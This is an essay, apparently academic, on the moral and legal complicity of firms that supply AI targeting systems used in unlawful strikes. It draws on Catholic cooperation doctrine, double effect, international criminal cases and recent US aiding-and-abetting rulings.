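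The Catholic Thing's *Cooperation with evil* (2014) instead counts help as immediate when it is essential to the wrong. This test works badly for long supply chains. If only one company's chips could run the targeting system, that company's help would be essential, and it would be in the same grade as someone who held the victim down. A better test is whether the helper takes part in carrying out the wrong.

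The lower grades are not much clearer. National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* places a nurse in an abortion operating room among proximate cooperators, and Flannery thinks that a reluctant medical student who hands over the instruments cooperates formally. Similar work in the same room can therefore count as remote, proximate or formal, depending on the writer. Grisez says that the old manualists never agreed on precise criteria either. He thinks closeness matters only when it accompanies something else that strengthens the reasons for refusing.

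### A ladder for a burglar

Liguori's own examples of help included holding a ladder for a thief. A hardware dealer could cooperate with a burglar in any of these ways.

| What the dealer does | Grade | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the ladder because he wants a rival robbed | Formal | Nothing |
| Doesn't want the robbery, but agrees to be paid out of the loot | Implicitly formal | Nothing |
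| Holds the ladder during the break-in, at gunpoint | Immediate material | A grave threat, since only property is at stake |
| Delivers the ladder to the house that night, knowing the plan | Proximate material | A serious reason, such as protecting his family |
| Sells the ladder in his shop to a man with a record of burglary | Remote material | Ordinary trade |

Many of the manual writers would have accepted the third row only because the burglar takes property. They would have said that no threat could justify holding the ladder if he were going to kill the people inside. This may partly explain why Liguori called holding a ladder for a thief "truly indifferent", although the pope had condemned the servant who carried one for his master. Flannery thinks Liguori was simply inconsistent about which acts are indifferent.

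The difference between the second row and the last helps in judging companies. A dealer who sells a ladder keeps the money whether or not anyone breaks in. If he takes a share of the loot, he earns nothing unless the burglary succeeds. A supplier can therefore ask whether it would lose anything it was counting on if the customer's wrongdoing stopped.

How strong the dealer's reason must be also depends, according to Grisez, on whether refusing would probably prevent the wrong and whether the dealer could pursue his own good purpose some other way. A dealer with a competing shop next door therefore has a somewhat weaker reason to refuse. But being replaceable doesn't count in his favor at all if his cooperation is formal.

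The moral grade of cooperation can also change over time. Grisez describes Helen, a secretary who types her employer's letters and notices that some contain lies. Typing them may be permissible. To advance her career, she then suggests an amendment that makes one of the lies more believable, and from then on she is cooperating formally. Later she learns that the company belongs to a crime syndicate, and the reason that justified her typing may no longer be enough. A firm that adjusts software for the same military customer month after month faces both risks, and the bishops' rule that hospitals must review their partnerships periodically would suit it.

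The manual writers were generous to material cooperators. Rubio (2022), in *Cooperation with Evil*, defends their tolerance for people with conflicting responsibilities but wants to balance it with the concern for people who suffer found in womanist theology, which is written from Black women's experience. Flannery similarly complains that the theory of cooperation covers the helper and the wrongdoer but leaves out the person they injure. The sympathetic examples are nearly always of people with little choice, such as a receptionist who can find no other job. A large technology company with thousands of customers can seldom claim to have so little choice about one contract.

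In variant B, the operator's commander is the principal, and an officer who knowingly carries out his order joins in the wrong itself. The fine-tuner cooperates materially and proximately, because it maintains the targeting system while its staff watch the unit strike occupied homes. The model developer's cooperation is remote if it sold general access and proximate if it signed a contract for this unit's target analysis. The cloud host cooperates remotely, because it runs the unit's software just as it runs any other customer's. The chip maker's cooperation is even more remote, because its involvement ended when it sold chips that the buyer could have used for almost anything.

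Lepora and Goodin's formula gave the same order, but most of the gap came from what each firm knew. Closeness to the wrongdoing and knowledge of it usually go together, and when they don't, knowledge seems the better guide. A cloud host that has seen proof of what the unit does needs a stronger reason to continue than a fine-tuner that has been thoroughly deceived.

### Whether intentions affect what is permissible

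Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the doctrine of double effect, arguing that a person's intentions do not determine whether an act is permissible. She imagined a pilot, ordered to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, who asks whether he may do it. She thought it would be absurd to reply that this depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs, when he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. T. M. Scanlon similarly argued that a bad intention can show what was wrong with a person's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

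The objection has considerable force for suppliers. Two fine-tuners might sell the same system to the same unit, with the same knowledge and on the same terms, while the managers of one despise the people in the buildings and the managers of the other wish them well. The contempt is a reason to think worse of the first firm, just as shared purpose was a reason to blame an accomplice more, but it is hard to believe that only the first firm should have refused the contract.

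Defenders of double effect ask how the critics can then explain what is wrong with terror bombing, given that both pilots kill the same number of people. The critics can answer that destroying a munitions factory is a military advantage that can justify some civilian deaths, while frightening the population is not. Whatever the pilots intend, both may bomb the town if it has a factory and the harm is proportionate, and neither may if it has no factory.

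Quinn would reply that the terror bomber wrongs his victims in a special way by treating them as available for his purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can also do permissible things for objectionable reasons of this kind. If such a reason made an act wrong, Quinn would have to condemn acts that the doctrine is supposed to allow.

A better reply is that intentions guide what people do next. If the civilians survive in their shelters, the terror bomber comes back the following night, while the tactical bomber goes home once the factory is destroyed. Thomson's pilot asks about a single raid, but a supplier's contract may last for years and involve hundreds of small decisions. Managers who want the commander to succeed will make those decisions differently from those looking for ways to restrain him. Scanlon could accept all this and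 say that the later decisions are wrong, not the intentions.

Grisez takes the point of view of the person deciding, and thinks an observer's may suit law better. That division seems sensible here. Outsiders should judge a sale mainly by what the firm knew and its reasons for selling, since they can check these against contracts and records. The firm's own managers should also ask what they hope for, because they will probably act on it.

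### Selling a tool for targeting

Suppose first that an army uses the fine-tuner's system lawfully, against enemy fighters and weapons depots, and takes proper precautions. The fine-tuner cannot call the fighters' deaths a side effect, because the product exists to find people and places to attack and would have failed if no attack ever succeeded. But the fine-tuner does not need that excuse, because killing enemy fighters in battle is not a wrong under the laws of war. The fine-tuner is therefore not cooperating in wrongdoing, unless one thinks the war itself is unjust.

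Aquinas forbade private persons to kill intentionally but made an exception for those with public authority, such as soldiers. A software company has no such authority. It can argue that it equips people who do, but that argument is weaker if its own employees choose the targets.

Civilian deaths in lawful strikes, by contrast, are side effects for both the fine-tuner and the officer, since both would be glad if no civilians were nearby. But the fine-tuner has its own duty to reduce these deaths. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI, observes that the parameters written into a targeting system can increase or reduce the side-effect killing that an army accepts. The paper draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that such deaths follow predictably from rules of engagement and choices of weapon, and fall into a moral blind spot because the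 law gives armies so much latitude.

A supplier can affect how many buildings are wrongly listed as targets by choosing the system's default score threshold. Suppose the system scores 100 buildings above 90%, of which 95 are military targets, and another 100 between 70% and 90%, of which 80 are. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 70% doubles the list and raises the number of wrong entries from 5 to 25. Nobody intends the 20 extra mistakes, but whoever set the default at 70% foresaw them and needs a reason for accepting them, even if an officer later approves each strike.

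Some designs make it doubtful that civilian deaths are side effects. A system might find a fighter by tracking his wife's phone and recommend a strike when the two are together. The army gains nothing from her death, so on the narrow view it is a side effect. But the designers used her to find him, and she dies partly as a result. By Quinn's test this looks like direct agency, which would need a much stronger justification than the incidental death of a neighbour.

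Even if the targeting is unlawful, a supplier may truthfully say that it did not intend the deaths. In variant B even the commander might truthfully say so, if the building held a command post and he did not care who else was there. His strike would then meet the second condition but fail the fourth. Both he and the fine-tuner could correctly call the deaths a side effect, but that would not justify what either of them did.

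The fine-tuner could become a formal cooperator. It might charge for each target the unit approves, so that its income depends on unlawful strikes as well as lawful ones. It might also retrain the ranking on the commander's past approvals, which would teach the system to find more of the occupied homes he likes to hit. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil* (Watt, 2021) also counts it as formal cooperation to intend someone's wrongful preparation for a further wrong. A firm that deliberately helped to draw up an unlawful target list would therefore cooperate formally even if the army never struck anything on it. *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (Thomistica, 2012) explains that double effect no longer applies once cooperation is formal, because the helper's own act is already bad and fails the first condition.

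Without any of these, the fine-tuner's cooperation remains material, and it is permissible only if the fine-tuner has a good enough reason. Albino Barrera, writing on Christian ethics and markets, notes that an act which others misuse can be merely "the occasion (but not the cause)" of their wrong, and may be permissible even if the misuse was foreseeable. That describes a shop selling ladders much better than a firm that maintains a targeting system for a unit whose strikes are often unlawful. On Liguori's scale, the wrong is as grave as any and the firm's help is close to it, so revenue is not a good enough reason.

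A stronger reason would be that the army is defending its country against an invasion and cannot survive without the system. Even this may not justify supplying the commander. If the firm can equip the rest of the army but exclude his unit, it can help defend the country without contributing to his strikes. If the ministry insists on all units or none, the firm has to weigh the country's defence against the people he will kill, and the doctrine contains no formula for doing so.

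## Criminal aiding and abetting

A criminal court trying the fine-tuner's managers would have to decide, yes or no, whether they had committed a defined offence, without weighing the country's defence against the lives of the people in the apartment building. Judges have decided that question in trials of arms dealers, factory owners and heads of state, so the law of aiding and abetting has cases about real suppliers, which the moral accounts lack.

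Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, describes the offence as international courts apply it. A prosecutor has to prove that:

1. someone else, the principal, committed a crime;
2. the accused helped, and the help had a substantial effect on the crime;
3. the accused had the required state of mind.

International judges have mostly agreed about the crime and the help. They have disagreed sharply about the state of mind.

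### A crime and substantial help

Only people can be principals, because a crime requires a guilty mind. Coco points out that if a fully autonomous system did everything, and no human had the necessary intent or knowledge, there would be no crime for anyone to aid. This is less of a problem with a decision-support system, because an officer approves each strike and may do so with a guilty mind.

The helper need not have agreed on anything with the principal, and may have acted long before the crime and far from it. A developer could therefore be guilty of aiding a crime on a battlefield that nobody from the company had ever visited.

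In *Blaškić* (2004), appeal judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that help can count as "substantial" without proof that the crime depended on it. A supplier therefore cannot escape conviction just by showing that a competitor would have made the same sale. But the help must have had some effect, so a spare mapping module that the army never used would generally not count, even if Kutz might fault the firm for its willingness to take part.

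The rule at the International Criminal Court (ICC) is less settled. In 2016, in a case about bribed witnesses, its judges held that the court's aiding provision sets no minimum size for the contribution. Coco finds the court's case law unclear and says there are persuasive reasons for requiring a substantial effect there too. Without that requirement, a company that supplies electricity would meet this element of the offence as easily as one that fine-tunes a model.

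### Knowledge or purpose

In the English case *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator noticed that a lorry leaving a colliery was nearly four tons overweight. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him his ticket. The Coal Board gained nothing from the overloading, but the court upheld its conviction for aiding and abetting. One of the judges, Patrick Devlin, said that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he is "interested only in the cash profit".

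Under the knowledge standard, a helper is guilty if he deliberately helps and knows that he is assisting a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this standard and required the helper to know the essential elements of the principal's crime. He did not have to know exactly which crime would be committed, as long as he knew that one of several probably would be, and one of them was committed. A fine-tuner that expects a unit to carry out unlawful strikes could meet this test without knowing which buildings the unit will hit.

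The purpose standard is stricter. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The judges in the bribery case read this to mean that the helper must aim to make the crime easier, and that knowing about it is not enough. He does not have to share every aim of the principal. Someone who deliberately helps a genocide can be guilty if he knows that the killers intend to destroy a people, even if he does not intend this himself.

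The difference between the knowledge and purpose standards matters most for sellers, who usually want to be paid and do not care what the buyer does next. Devlin's gun seller is guilty under the knowledge standard but probably not under the purpose standard, unless his payment depends on the murder. The knowledge standard corresponds roughly to material cooperation and the purpose standard to formal cooperation, but Liguori excused material cooperators who had a good enough reason, and the knowledge standard has no such exception.

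### The dispute over specific direction

Momčilo Perišić headed the general staff of the Yugoslav army during the war in Bosnia. His army sent weapons, ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced Perišić to 27 years in prison, largely for aiding and abetting crimes in both places.

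The appeal judges acquitted Perišić in February 2013. They held that the prosecution must show that a helper who is remote from the crimes specifically directed his help towards them. Perišić had supported the Bosnian Serb war effort as a whole, and the army was also fighting an ordinary war. The ruling comes close to a legal version of the general-purpose defence, because help that an army could use lawfully was not enough to convict, even when the helper knew about the crimes.

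Seven months later, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow *Perišić*. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, had supplied arms, ammunition and other support to rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians in Sierra Leone. His lawyers relied on the *Perišić* judgment, but the judges held that customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, did not require specific direction and that knowledge was enough. They upheld his sentence of 50 years.

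In January 2014, a differently composed appeal bench of the Yugoslavia tribunal explicitly rejected *Perišić* in *Šainović*. The ruling on this point concerned one of Šainović's co-defendants, General Vladimir Lazarević, whose troops took part in expelling Albanians from Kosovo. The judges upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting and sentenced him to 14 years. Perišić stayed free because the tribunal refused to reopen his case.

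The worry behind *Perišić* is reasonable. Governments arm their allies, and almost any army in a long war commits some crimes. If knowing that were enough for liability, ministers in many countries would be accomplices. But the rule protected too many suppliers, because nearly every criminal army also does some lawful fighting, and a distant supplier could nearly always say that it had meant to support only that. Requiring a substantial effect on the crimes themselves, and knowledge of them, seems a better way to protect a minister who sends trucks to a mostly law-abiding ally.

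### Helping a group

Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if the contributor either aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. The knowledge condition, 25(3)(d)(ii), does not require the contributor to want a crime to happen.

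The court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in this way in 2014. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro. A majority of the judges instead found that he had helped the attackers obtain and distribute weapons, knowing what they intended to do to the village. They sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

The law blog Rethinking SLIC argues that ICC prosecutors pursuing an arms trader are always likely to choose the route with the lowest mental requirement, so knowledge would in practice be enough there too. The purpose wording in article 25(3)(c) would then matter much less than it seems to. According to Coco, a supplier that knowingly provides or maintains an AI system for a client that it knows intends to use the system for crimes may fall within article 25(3)(d).

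This narrows the gap between the standards but does not close it, because article 25(3)(d) requires a group. If the commander in variant B tells his officers that the building is empty and they believe him, he has subordinates but no accomplices. A supplier who knew exactly what the commander was doing would then fall outside article 25(3)(d), and could still escape liability under article 25(3)(c) for lack of purpose.

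### Business suppliers in court

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, to the German army and the SS. The buyers used it to kill lice and, at Auschwitz, to kill people. A British military court tried Tesch in March 1946 with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The defendants said they had sold the gas as a pesticide. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, said the court had to be sure that Allied nationals had been killed with the gas, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew the gas was for killing human beings.

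A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described discussing the gassing of Jews with army leaders. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, whom the British hanged that May, and acquitted Drosihn, the technician. The judge advocate had asked whether any evidence showed that Drosihn could influence or prevent the deliveries, since without that power even knowing about the gassing would not make him guilty.

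Two years later an American military tribunal at Nuremberg considered the same gas when it tried executives of the chemical conglomerate IG Farben. IG Farben owned a large share of Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B, and three of the defendants sat on a Degesch supervisory committee. The judges accepted that the SS had used the gas for mass murder, but they acquitted the three men of supplying it. They found that large orders from concentration camps did not prove the men knew of the murders, because crowded camps with poor sanitation also needed pesticide.

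The prosecution indicted 24 IG Farben executives. One was too ill for trial, the tribunal acquitted ten of all charges, and it sentenced the other 13 to between one and a half and eight years, mainly for plundering factories in occupied countries and using slave labour. New Lines Institute's *Preventing Industrialized Atrocity* takes the trial as proof that economic contribution is not morally neutral. The slave labour convictions support that, but they punished men for what their own company did to its workers. The verdict on the gas is more useful for suppliers. The gas had an obvious lawful use, which protected people who knew its quantity and destination, but not Tesch, because there was evidence that somebody had told him what it was for.

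Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, used a similar defence. In the 1980s he sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing and in making mustard gas. He said he thought it was for textiles. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16.5 in 2009 because the proceedings had taken too long.

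Under Dutch law, a person acts intentionally if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result, so prosecutors did not have to show that van Anraat wanted anyone gassed. They failed on a more serious charge, complicity in genocide, because they could not prove that he knew of an intention to destroy the Kurds. His knowledge determined both whether he was guilty and which crime he had aided.

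The Lafarge case shows that prosecutors can prosecute a company as well as its managers. Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war, and its Syrian subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to let staff and materials through. In 2022 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted it of financing terrorism, fined it €1.125 million and sentenced its former chief executive to six years in prison.

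A separate French investigation into whether Lafarge was also complicit in crimes against humanity was still open at the time of the verdict. In that investigation, a lower court had dropped the accusation on the ground that Lafarge only wanted to keep its plant going, but France's highest criminal court reversed this in 2021. It held that accomplices need not share the principal's plan, as long as they know that the principal is committing or about to commit such crimes and that their help will make the crimes easier. It also held that a commercial motive is irrelevant. Devlin reached nearly the same conclusion about the gun seller.

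American criminal law is more lenient toward indifferent suppliers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, contrasts two prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to remove incriminating words and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had expressed doubt that they could prove intent.

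Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it benefited mainly criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The guide expects AI providers that sell a general-purpose system in the ordinary way to be in a similar position. It also quotes Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, who said in 2025 that developers of "neutral tools" without criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. A fine-tuner cannot easily claim to sell a neutral tool, because it shapes its product around one customer, though that customer's purpose may be lawful.

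### AI suppliers under the Rome Statute

In *Contemporary accomplices*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Villar Orero (2026) asks whether providers of AI targeting systems could face criminal liability for war crimes under the Rome Statute. Chatham House (2026) asks a related question about firms whose digital infrastructure others use to commit international crimes. *Rethinking SLIC* reports that the International Criminal Court prosecutor's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes covers people who facilitate them, including by means of AI.

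The ICC can try people but not companies. When states negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998, France proposed giving the court power over companies, but many countries had no corporate criminal liability in their own law, and the proposal failed. A prosecutor must therefore find a particular manager or engineer who helped and had the required state of mind. In the invented case, the fine-tuner's support staff watched the unit strike occupied homes, while a manager renewed the contract. If the staff never told the manager about the strikes, he lacks the required knowledge, and the staff, like Drosihn, may lack the necessary power. So the firm's employees can know enough between them without any one of them being guilty.

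In variant A there is no crime to aid, even if the officer was careless. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends to attack civilians, and an officer who honestly believes that the building is a command post lacks that intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, so an officer who approved the strike despite strong reasons to doubt the system might have been guilty there.

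A supplier can still be guilty as a principal in variant A, because Article 25(3)(a) covers committing a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Coco imagines a state's cyber specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that the enemy's army bombs hospitals by mistake. An engineer at the fine-tuner who deliberately rigged the ranking in the same way would be committing the crime through the officer. This would not apply to an engineer who only knew that the system made many mistakes, since he did not mean the attacks to hit civilians.

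In variant B the commander is a principal, whether or not the building held a military target. The targeting system helped him find the building and speed up the strike, which is probably a substantial effect even though he might have used a paper list instead. If the fine-tuner's managers read their staff's reports and kept maintaining the system for the money, their guilt depends on which test the court applies.

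| Test | What the managers must have known or wanted | Likely result for them |
|---|---|---|
| *Taylor* and *Šainović* | Knew their help would assist a probable crime | Guilty |
| *Perišić* | The same, with help specifically directed to the crime | Not guilty, if the unit also struck lawful targets |
| Rome Statute, 25(3)(c) | Wanted to make the crime easier | Not guilty |
| Rome Statute, 25(3)(d)(ii) | Knew that a group intended the crime | Guilty, if the officers shared the commander's plan |
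| US federal law | Wanted the crime to succeed | Not guilty |

The chip maker's managers would be acquitted under all of these tests because they had only read general news about the war. The managers of a cloud host or a model developer that sold general access would probably be acquitted too, since they knew nothing about the unit. But a developer that signed a contract for this unit's target analysis, and then received the same reports as the fine-tuner, would be in much the same position as the fine-tuner.

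### Digital co-perpetrators

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that the ordinary rules leave too many people outside criminal liability. When officers approve a machine's recommendations with hardly any scrutiny, an unlawful strike may occur without anyone intending it. The paper rejects strict liability, which would punish people without fault and require amending the Rome Statute. It proposes that courts treat the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator", without indicting it, and treat programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders as its accessories. These people would be liable if they knew or should have known that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards.

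Scharf and Bazzy build on the Katanga judgment, which they read as accepting conscious participation in a system of violence with foreseeable results as a basis for liability. Katanga did not fire a weapon, but the attackers relied on weapons he helped provide. A supplier that goes ahead despite a known and substantial risk of unlawful harm seems comparable to them.

The comparison with Katanga is weakest on intent. He helped people who intended to commit crimes, and he knew that they did. An AI system that confuses apartment buildings with command posts has no intent, so on Coco's analysis there is no crime for the programmer to assist. Article 25(3)(d) also requires knowledge of the group's intention, and its text does not include the lower standard of "should have known". Scharf and Bazzy say that their proposal needs only flexibility in applying existing law. But the Rome Statute forbids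 judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and counting software as a perpetrator looks very much like such an extension.

Their argument about incentives is stronger, because a rule based on knowledge discourages developers from looking for defects. Chatham House sees limited scope for individual responsibility when an AI system behaves unforeseeably, unless the people involved know that their weapon mistakes civilians for lawful targets. A new offence of negligently supplying a dangerous targeting system would address the problem more honestly than treating a machine as an accomplice, but legislators would have to create it, and many would hesitate to imprison engineers for carelessness.

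In *Code of War*, Bechrakis notes that aiding and abetting was not developed for systems in which many people shape a decision before anyone reaches the battlefield. Her proposal is more modest: she wants courts to apply the existing offences to design choices as well as to the final act. That is feasible where there is a human principal and the designers knew about him, and under the knowledge standard it would cover the managers in variant B.

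### Where law and morality part

The legal and moral rankings of the suppliers in variant B are similar except at the bottom, where the chip maker gets a little blame under Lepora and Goodin's formula and none in a criminal court. This difference is sensible because a court has to decide whether to send someone to prison, and a small amount of blame spread over thousands of suppliers is a poor reason to do so.

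Other differences are harder to defend. Under the ICC's rule on contributing to a group's crime, the managers' guilt depends on whether the commander's officers shared the plan, even though this changes neither the danger to the people in the building nor what the managers knew about it. The purpose standard acquits a supplier that foresees a massacre but wants only the fee, though neither Lepora and Goodin nor Liguori would acquit it. Courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but a manager who negligently failed to learn the facts will usually avoid conviction too.

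The offence also excludes help that does not lead to a crime. A firm that deliberately helps draw up an unlawful target list has cooperated formally, but it has aided no crime if a ceasefire begins before the commander attacks anything on the list.

Criminal law can be harsher than morality. If the militias in the Rwandan refugee camps used the aid agencies' food to sustain further killings, and the food had a substantial effect on those killings, an aid worker who knew this could meet all the elements of aiding and abetting under the knowledge standard. Lepora and Goodin's account can justify such help as the lesser evil, but a court applying the knowledge standard could not acquit on that ground unless a separate defence such as necessity applied. The worker's protection may therefore depend on a prosecutor deciding not to bring the case.

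## Civil suits and companies' human rights duties

Victims may be able to sue a supplier even if it is not prosecuted. The families of the people who died in the apartment building could claim money from a company as well as from its managers, and in most courts they would only have to show that their account is more likely true than not. But they would need a law that gives them the right to sue, which American lawyers call a cause of action. Many of the largest AI suppliers are American, and since 2023 the US Supreme Court has decided three cases that make it much harder to sue a company for helping a wrongdoer.

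### Terrorists on a social media platform

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman trained by Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets American victims of international terrorism claim three times their losses. In 2016 Congress had extended the act to cover anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to a terrorist act by a group on the government's list of foreign terrorist organisations.

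Congress told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. In that case, a woman kept the accounts for her partner's burglaries, and the court held her liable when he killed a householder, although she had not known he would. Under *Halberstam*, a helper is liable if the principal's wrongful act caused the injury, the helper was generally aware of having a role in something illegal, and the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

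The relatives alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had failed to remove its accounts. An appeals court allowed the suit to continue, but the Supreme Court unanimously ended it in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

The Court accepted that the companies knew they played some part in what Islamic State was doing. But Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in someone else's wrong. The companies treated Islamic State like their billion other users, and the relatives mainly complained that the companies had failed to act. Courts seldom treat a failure to act as help unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Very little connected the platforms to the Reina attack in particular.

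The judges found it hard to say how far this protection should extend. At the hearing described in *Reading Minds* (Mentzer, 2025), Justice Elena Kagan asked about a bank that knew Osama bin Laden was using his account for terrorism, and the government's lawyer said the bank could be liable. Justice Samuel Alito then asked about a telephone company that had been told a gangster was running his business over its line, and the lawyer answered, "Perhaps not. Probably not." Both companies know which customer is the criminal, so knowledge alone does not explain the different answers.

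Thomas left room for liability if a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would help a foreseeable attack. A targeting system fits the second description much better than a social media account does.

The Court also left unclear what state of mind a helper must have to be liable. Mentzer finds criminal law's knowledge and purpose standards in the opinion, along with an intermediate one, intent to facilitate. In Mentzer's example, a telecommunications company sells equipment to a business owned by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who tell it that some of the devices are for a "foreign disruption", which turns out to be a terrorist attack. The company would probably be liable under the knowledge standard if it understood what the phrase meant, but probably would not be under the purpose standard. Mentzer instead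 proposes a sliding scale, on which a company that knew less would be liable only if it had helped more, and one that helped less would be liable only if it had known more.

### Guns and known bad dealers

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding the illegal sales that supply its drug cartels. It alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, imposed no controls on their distributors, and designed and advertised guns to appeal to cartels. Federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, with an exception for a maker that knowingly breaks a law on gun sales, including by aiding and abetting someone else's violation. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's allegations did not meet the exception.

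*S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes at length from Kagan's reasoning, which contrasted *Taamneh* with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This one was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Kagan concluded that an ordinary merchant is not liable for misuse just because he knows some will occur. To be liable, he must promote the crime and "make it his own".

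Mexico's complaint fell short of this. It did not name any dealer or identify any specific illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think the manufacturers kept track of what individual dealers did. The manufacturers also sold to good and bad dealers on the same terms. Kagan doubted whether selling to known bad dealers could ever, on its own, count as aiding and abetting.

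The distance between a manufacturer and a dealer matters a good deal for AI suppliers. A chip maker whose processors reach an army through a server builder is in much the same position as the gun makers. A fine-tuner deals directly with the army, knows the unit by name, and adapts the product to it. Its position is closer to that of the supplier in *Direct Sales*, particularly if it has also received official warnings.

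The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) criticises the Court's distinction between acting and failing to act. A driver who hits a pedestrian has plainly done something, but one could also describe him as merely failing to brake. Similarly, a company that keeps selling to a criminal can describe itself as merely failing to stop. The comment adds that companies can easily exploit this, because a long record of routine sales makes the next one look like nothing new.

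This is a good objection, because every shipment is an act, and a company that ships again after a credible warning knows more than it did the last time. The Court's approach seems even less suitable for AI services, where a customer's access continues until somebody ends it. A supplier could describe years of service to a criminal unit as a single failure to cancel, though its engineers' updates and support calls would be harder to describe that way.

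The ruling does not settle cases outside the gun industry. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the same practices might or might not count as aiding and abetting under other laws. The families could also sue an AI company for negligence, a type of claim that the gun statute largely prevents victims of gun crime from making.

### A surveillance system for persecuting Falun Gong

The allegations were much more serious in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 23 June 2026. The plaintiffs are members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, and relatives of members. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent sets out their account. No court has tried the facts, and the judges took the allegations as true only to decide whether the suit could continue.

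According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide system, the Golden Shield, for tracking Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, campaigned for the work. Its sales brochures described its products as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and its internal files referred to members as "viruses". Its engineers in the United States designed tools that identified individual members from their internet activity. Cisco continued to support and upgrade the system, and later added video surveillance with facial recognition. The plaintiffs say that officials used the system to find and arrest members, and used its information to pressure them under torture.

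If this is true, Cisco built a tool for one customer and advertised it for a wrongful purpose. It therefore cannot rely on the defence that worked for Twitter, which offered the same service to everyone and stood back.

The plaintiffs sued in 2011 under two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over suits by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law. In *Sosa* (2004) the Supreme Court had held that judges could, with great caution, allow a few modern claims under that statute. One plaintiff, an American citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture.

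The Court ruled six to three for Cisco on the 1789 statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that only Congress may create new rights to sue for violations of international law, partly because such suits affect foreign policy. Courts therefore cannot hear claims for aiding those violations either. The Court left in place three claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

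The vote on the 1991 act was eight to one. Barrett reasoned that the act does not mention aiding and abetting, and that a person who merely helps a torturer does not "subject" anyone to torture. Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result but disagreed with what they saw as a requirement that Congress use particular words.

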